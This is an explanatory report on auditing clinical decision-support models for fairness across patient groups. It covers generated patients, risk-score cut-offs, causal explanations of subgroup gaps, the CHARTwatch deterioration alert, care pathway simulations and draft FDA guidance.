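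### Groups with no real patients

Generated patients would be most valuable for groups that are missing from the data, but an auditor then has no real patients to compare them with. CompDiff studied part of this problem by removing 16 combinations of age, sex and race from the training data and then having the generator produce X-rays for those groups. The images resembled real X-rays from the same groups more closely, on average, than images from two rival generators did. Two radiologists who didn't know which images were real rated their realism at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.92 for real images.

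These tests measured how realistic the images looked, not whether a classifier made as many mistakes on them as on real images. A generated X-ray can look realistic and still show pneumonia more clearly than is usual in that group, which would make the classifier seem to miss fewer cases than it does. The researchers could have checked this, since they had real images of the removed groups, but they tested their audit method only with generators trained on the usual mix of patients.

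A hospital could run a similar check on a group with plenty of patients. It would remove most of them from the generator's training data, audit the classifier on generated replacements, and compare the result with the classifier's performance on the removed patients. The audit's error in that group might still differ from its error in a group with no patients. In both the CT and the X-ray study, the generated images were less accurate for the larger groups than for the smaller ones, and neither study explains why.

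## From simulated gaps to patients in hospital

An alert that misses more sick patients in one group harms them only if the missing warning delays their treatment and the delay worsens their outcome. Five steps connect the model to that outcome: the model calculates a score, the hospital's cut-off determines whether the score triggers an alert, a clinician responds or doesn't, the response changes the treatment, and the treatment changes the outcome.

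Nearly all the experiments so far stop at the second step. In most simulated data, a patient's outcome is the same whether or not the alert fires. Neher and Wolfson's generator includes treatment, but as a source of distorted outcomes rather than as a response to an alert.

The missing steps can enlarge a gap, shrink it or reverse it. Suppose that a sepsis alert helps patients only by getting them treated earlier. Then

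deaths avoided = septic patients × TPR × share not yet recognized × share of alerts acted on × fall in risk of death

With invented figures for 1,000 septic patients in each group, and a fall of 5 percentage points in the risk of death for each patient treated earlier:

| | TPR | Flagged patients not yet recognized | Alerts acted on | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 10 |
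| Group B, only the TPR differs | 60% | 50% | 50% | 7.5 |
| Group B, clinicians also act on fewer alerts | 60% | 50% | 30% | 4.5 |
| Group B, clinicians recognize fewer cases unaided | 60% | 80% | 50% | 12 |

In a simulated audit, the TPR gap would be 20 points for all three versions of group B. In the last version, the alert helps group B more than group A, but group B may still be worse off overall because its patients depend more on the alert.

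The response can also affect the next score, because almost all systems for spotting sepsis early use laboratory results and repeated vital signs as inputs, according to *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*.

### Where the cut-off falls

*Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) applied three widely used risk scores to patients at two Stanford hospitals to examine the decisions that would follow from the scores. For each score, the researchers identified the patients who, under the matching guideline, would have gone untreated or been considered for early discharge, and counted how many died or had a stroke.

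CHA2DS2-VASc, which predicts stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, ranked stroke risk more accurately among Hispanic patients than in any other racial or ethnic group, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.66 overall. Yet under the 2014 American guideline, which recommends anticoagulants from a score of 2, untreated Hispanic patients had the highest stroke rate of any untreated group, at 3.30%. The score was poorly calibrated just below the cut-off, where Hispanic patients with a score of 1 had a slightly higher stroke risk than those with other scores. This error affected treatment because patients with a score of 1 were left untreated, which would not have happened if the error had been well above the cut-off.

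The score gives women an extra point, and the 2020 guideline cancels this by raising the threshold for women to 3. Under that guideline the stroke rate among untreated Hispanic patients fell to 1.78%, and the study concludes that the disparity vanishes. But the 2020 guideline leaves more women untreated and treats nobody whom the old one left untreated, so the number of strokes among untreated Hispanic patients can't have fallen. The rate fell because the untreated group grew, by at least 85% on these figures. The Hispanic patients who were at risk under the old guideline would still go untreated.

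Two groups with the same AUC can also have different outcomes. The simplified Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index helps doctors decide which patients with a blood clot in the lung can go home early. Its AUC was 0.58 for both White and Hispanic patients. Among White patients with the lowest score, who might have been considered for early discharge, 12.8% died within 30 days, significantly more than among Hispanic patients with that score. For Black patients the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, but too few of them had the lowest score to estimate their death rate reliably.

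Some of the other differences are less certain than the study suggests. The liver disease score MELD helps determine who gets a transplant, and hospitals typically avoid listing patients who score below 15. Among patients with scores below 15, 2.07% of women and 1.21% of men died, which the study reports as a highly significant difference (P < .001). However, the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.78% to 3.64% for women and from 0.45% to 2.08% for men, and the difference is only about one standard error. The researchers got these intervals by resampling their data 1,000 times, and the tiny P value may come from treating the resampled results as 1,000 separate observations.

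The study also applied the guidelines after the fact. Some patients below a cut-off may have received treatment anyway, so their outcomes may differ from those the guidelines would have produced.

### When the best model has a gap

Auditors normally treat unequal error rates as a sign of a flaw in the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper by a team led by Stephen Pfohl at Google, argues that this sign is unreliable, because performance can differ between groups even when the model is the best possible one for each group.

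Suppose that every patient has a true disease risk of 10%, 30% or 50%, that the model knows each patient's risk exactly, and that the alert flags anyone above 40%:

| True risk | Patients in group A | Patients in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 500 |
| 30% | 200 | 400 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |

Each group has 220 sick patients. The alert flags 100 of them in group A (a TPR of 45%) and 50 in group B (23%). The FPR is 13% in group A and 6% in group B, and accuracy is 78% in both. The disease is equally common in the two groups, but calibration and equalized odds still conflict because group B has more patients at moderate risk and fewer at high risk.

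To match group A's TPR, the hospital would have to flag about 167 of group B's patients with a 30% risk while not flagging patients in group A with the same risk. The model doesn't need correcting, but the gap still matters to patients, since 170 sick people in group B get no alert, compared with 120 in group A. A better test for patients at moderate risk would help them more than adjusting the model.

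Pfohl's team uses causal diagrams to work out when to expect such gaps. An arrow means that one thing causes another. In some diagrams the features cause the disease, as smoking causes lung cancer, and in others the disease causes the features, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. A double-headed arrow stands for an unmeasured factor, such as living conditions, that differs between the groups. The table shows what the diagrams guarantee for the best model that doesn't use group membership:

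| Setting | Diagram | What differs between groups | Same score, same risk? | Equal TPR and FPR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | group ↔ features → disease | The features | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Outcome shift | features → disease ↔ group | The risk for the same features | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Label shift | group ↔ disease → features | How common the disease is | Not guaranteed | Yes |
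| Presentation shift | disease → features ↔ group | How the disease shows itself | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The example with three risk levels is a covariate shift. The blood marker that reads too low in group B and the marker with the weak signal are both presentation shifts.

If the model can use group membership, a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups in all four settings, but error rates may still differ between the groups in any of them. In the team's simulations, adding group membership as an input generally improved predictions in every setting except covariate shift, where it carries no extra information. The TPR and FPR did not always improve. Often the model caught more sick patients but raised more false alarms, or the reverse, so a hospital that monitored only one of these rates could reject the better model.

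The researchers propose a controlled comparison. An auditor calculates performance in a group, then again in the whole population, with patients weighted so that their mix of features matches the group's. If the two results agree, the different mix of features explains the gap. In the example, weighting the whole population to match group B's mix of risks produces a TPR of 23%, the same as in group B.

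Their simulations confirmed that this check depends on the causal setting. Matching on features accounted for the gaps under covariate shift. Matching on the disease did so under label shift, provided that the model didn't use group membership. (When the features almost reveal the group, as they may in medical images, matching on features works whatever the setting.)

The team also tried the check on data from the American Community Survey, a US census survey for which the true diagram is unknown. One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and another predicted whether they had public health insurance. For income, the features explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups, and adding race improved the predictions only slightly. For insurance, the features generally didn't explain the differences, and adding race improved predictions for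 nearly every group. The insurance result would give an auditor reason to suspect that the model lacked information relevant to some groups.

A very poor model can still pass the controlled comparison. If the alert in the example flagged only the patients with a 10% risk, it would make the same errors in both groups at each risk level, and the weighted comparison would show no gap. The method therefore complements the ordinary subgroup results but can't replace them.

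### Patients who never enter the data

Both kinds of audit can also fail when some patients are missing from the records. Suppose half of group B's healthy patients never appear, perhaps because they can't afford to see a doctor unless they feel very ill. Among group B patients with a true risk of 20%, there is one sick patient for every four healthy ones. The records contain one for every two, so the recorded risk is 33%.

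A model that uses group membership and learns from these records will estimate the patients' risk at 33%. It will appear well calibrated in every check on the same records, although it overestimates the patients' true risk by 13 percentage points. The analyst can't correct this without knowing, or assuming, how patients came to be in the data.

The diagrams show which kinds of selection cause problems. If selection depends only on the features or the group, the best model for each group remains correct for the patients who were left out. If it depends only on the outcome, the predicted risks are wrong but still mean the same thing in both groups. If it depends on the outcome together with the group or the features, the predicted risks can also mean different things in each group. In the stroke study where most mitigation attempts didn't narrow the gap, selection depended on the outcome, because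 patients without a stroke needed longer records to be included.

A simulation that includes this selection can test such a case, because the experimenter also has data on the missing patients and can measure the model's errors on everyone.

All of this assumes that predicting well for every group is the right goal, which the paper says nobody should take for granted. The goal makes sense, for example, when sicker patients benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone who needs it. A hospital with a full intensive care unit doesn't meet the second condition.

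### A deterioration alert in use

CHARTwatch, a system developed at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, estimates the risk that a patient on a general medicine ward will die or need intensive care. *From compute to care* describes how staff learn the result. A script collects laboratory results and vital signs every hour and assigns each patient to a risk group. A high-risk result goes straight to the phones of the doctors and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. The doctors also see each patient's risk group in the software they use to organize their teams, and charge nurses get an email twice a day.

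Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that unanticipated deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital introduced the system. The study wasn't randomized. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, it compared general medicine patients before and after the change (13,649 admissions) and also looked at specialist wards without the alerts (8,470 admissions).

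In *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom, Siddiqi and colleagues (2025) then asked whether the system served different groups equally. They compared patients by age, sex, homelessness, and their neighborhood's material resources and share of racialized residents and newcomers. The system was in use from late 2020 to mid-2022. To compare similar patients from before then, they calculated which of the earlier patients it would have marked as high-risk. They also weighted the admissions to balance the two periods.

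The predictions had a broadly similar TPR in all groups. The FPR was higher among the oldest patients than among younger ones, and the researchers found no meaningful difference by sex, homelessness or neighborhood. The age difference isn't necessarily a fault. In the example with three risk levels, the model is perfect, yet its FPR is twice as high in the group with more high-risk patients. Older patients probably have high-risk features more often, but we can't tell from error rates alone whether that explains the whole difference.

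After the system went live, nurses recorded vital signs more often in every group, and doctors prescribed more antibiotics. Among patients experiencing homelessness, the share with a new code status order, which records whether staff should try to resuscitate a patient, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. The alert came with a standard procedure that included discussing the goals of care, so it may have prompted conversations that staff had previously missed with homeless patients. These figures don't show what the patients chose or how well anyone explained the choice.

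Prescriptions of steroids rose significantly in some groups, including men and people from better-off neighborhoods. This is limited evidence of unequal care, because a rise can be significant among men and non-significant among women even when the two changes are almost identical. Only a direct test of the difference between the changes could show that they differed.

Deaths among patients who were not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall. Colacci and colleagues found no significant differences in these deaths within groups after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also found no significant changes by group in total deaths or transfers to intensive care.

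The mortality results provide little evidence about whether the benefit was equal across groups. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 2.1% to 1.6% requires about 11,400 patients in each period. A group that made up a tenth of the 13,649 admissions in the earlier evaluation would have fewer than 700 in each period if the periods were equal in size. Even if that group's death rate fell by the same half a percentage point, the test would have only about a 10% chance of detecting it. Comparing the size of the fall between two groups would require even more patients. The researchers didn't examine intersectional subgroups, because too few patients in them had died or gone to intensive care.

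They also lacked reliable data on race, gender identity and language, and used neighborhoods as a substitute for race. This substitution can hide much of a racial gap, because both types of neighborhood contain racialized and other patients.

The researchers also had no data on how clinicians used the alerts, so the third of the five steps is missing from this evaluation too. If doctors had responded more slowly to alerts about some patients, the researchers could have seen only the later effects on treatment and outcomes. The system ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, so other changes in hospital care may have contributed to the differences between the periods, even though the researchers excluded patients admitted for COVID-19 or influenza.

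A simulated audit could have checked the TPR and FPR in advance, but it would not have predicted a tenfold rise in code status orders for homeless patients, because that rise came from the procedure the hospital attached to the alert.

Another deployed system performed less evenly across patient groups. *Validation of a proprietary deterioration index model* (Byrd, 2023) reports that bias measures were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. Byrd recommends that hospitals test models from outside developers on their own patients.

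### Simulating the ward as well as the patients

A care pathway simulation lets researchers study the later steps of care before a hospital turns the software on. It generates patients and models the staff, beds, waiting times and treatments they encounter. Dorosan, Chen and colleagues reviewed such simulations in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026). Their search of several databases found at least 886 studies that developed or evaluated clinical decision support over three decades. Fewer than 3% of these studies, at most about 26, simulated the care pathway, and most of the simulations appeared after 2019.

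Some of these studies use dynamic simulations, which follow events over time, for example as patients arrive, wait and see a doctor. Others use state-based models, in which patients move between conditions such as stable, deteriorating and dead with set probabilities. Dorosan and colleagues also distinguish between decoupled and integrated designs. In a decoupled design, researchers finish training the model and then place it in a simulated workflow, sometimes repeating the test under different assumptions. In an integrated design, they use the simulation results to improve the model's recommendations, then run the simulation again. Researchers often measured effects on patients, processes and cost-effectiveness, but paid little attention to staff well-being.

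A queue shows why the workflow matters for group differences. Take the blood marker that reads 0.5 too low in group B. With a cut-off of 1.0 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the alert catches 84% of sick patients in both, and an audit that ended there would find no gap. Now suppose that the groups are equal in size, that 10% of each is sick, and that the response team has time for only half the alerts:

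| How the team chooses patients | Sick patients seen, group A | Sick patients seen, group B |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 42% | 42% |
| Highest marker reading first | 73% | 54% |

If the team sees patients with the highest readings first, a gap of 19 points appears. Group-specific thresholds corrected who gets an alert, but group B's patients still have readings that are too low, so these patients go to the back of the queue. Seeing patients in order of arrival avoids the gap but helps fewer sick patients overall. Ranking patients by a risk estimate that corrects for the faulty device would avoid the gap without reducing the number of sick patients helped.

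The weakness of these simulations is that their designers have to decide how the simulated clinicians behave. If they assume that doctors act on half of all alerts regardless of the patient's group, the simulation can't show whether real doctors act on fewer alerts for some groups. Estimating response rates by group requires data on how clinicians use alerts, which the CHARTwatch evaluation lacked. Until a hospital has these data, it can run the simulation with equal and unequal response rates and see how much the simulated patient outcomes change.

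A hospital can also limit the simulation to questions that depend less on human behavior. For instance, the number of alerts per shift depends on the model, the cut-off and the number of patients. If the simulation shows that the team will regularly have more alerts than it can handle, the rule for choosing which alerts to handle needs an audit too.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, companies must satisfy the FDA to sell clinical decision support that legally counts as a medical device. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes the evidence they should submit. It defines AI bias as a potential tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic but sometimes unforeseeable way, which can affect safety and effectiveness for some or all of the intended patients.

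The draft recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, for example by race, ethnicity, sex and age. It also recommends using representative data for development, testing and monitoring, and evaluating performance across subgroups. Similar benefit is a more demanding standard than similar performance, because benefit depends on all five steps from score to outcome and performance depends only on the first two. The draft covers some of the later steps by asking companies to describe how the device fits into the clinical workflow, which settings, such as alert thresholds, users can change, and how those settings might affect decisions.

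According to the law firm summary in Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, companies should plan their subgroup analysis in advance and generally cover sex, gender, age, race, ethnicity, features of the disease, clinical site and the equipment that collected the data. Including equipment makes sense because an analysis by race might detect the effect of a fault like the low-reading device without identifying the cause.

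None of this is binding, and even once the guidance is final, it would represent the FDA's current thinking and companies could use another approach that satisfies the law. *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Werner, 2025) reports that the public comment period closed in April 2025 and that some commenters asked for stronger expectations on demographic fairness testing. The guidance was still a draft in September 2025.

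The recommendations on performance testing are built around patients from real clinical sites. According to Mondaq, test data should come from different sites than the training data. That recommendation would be hard to meet with patients generated from the training hospital's records. The device regulations that the draft cites allow testing under "actual or simulated use conditions", but this phrase concerns the conditions in which people use the device and doesn't establish that generated patients can stand in for real ones. A company that wanted to enlarge a small subgroup with generated patients would be proposing a novel way to validate its device, and FDA encourages companies to discuss novel methods with it early.

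With real test data, small groups are a problem again. If a company tests an alert on 300 patients with the disease and 5% of them belong to one racial group, that group has 15 patients. By Roy and colleagues' formula, the minimum detectable gap for that group is about 47 percentage points.
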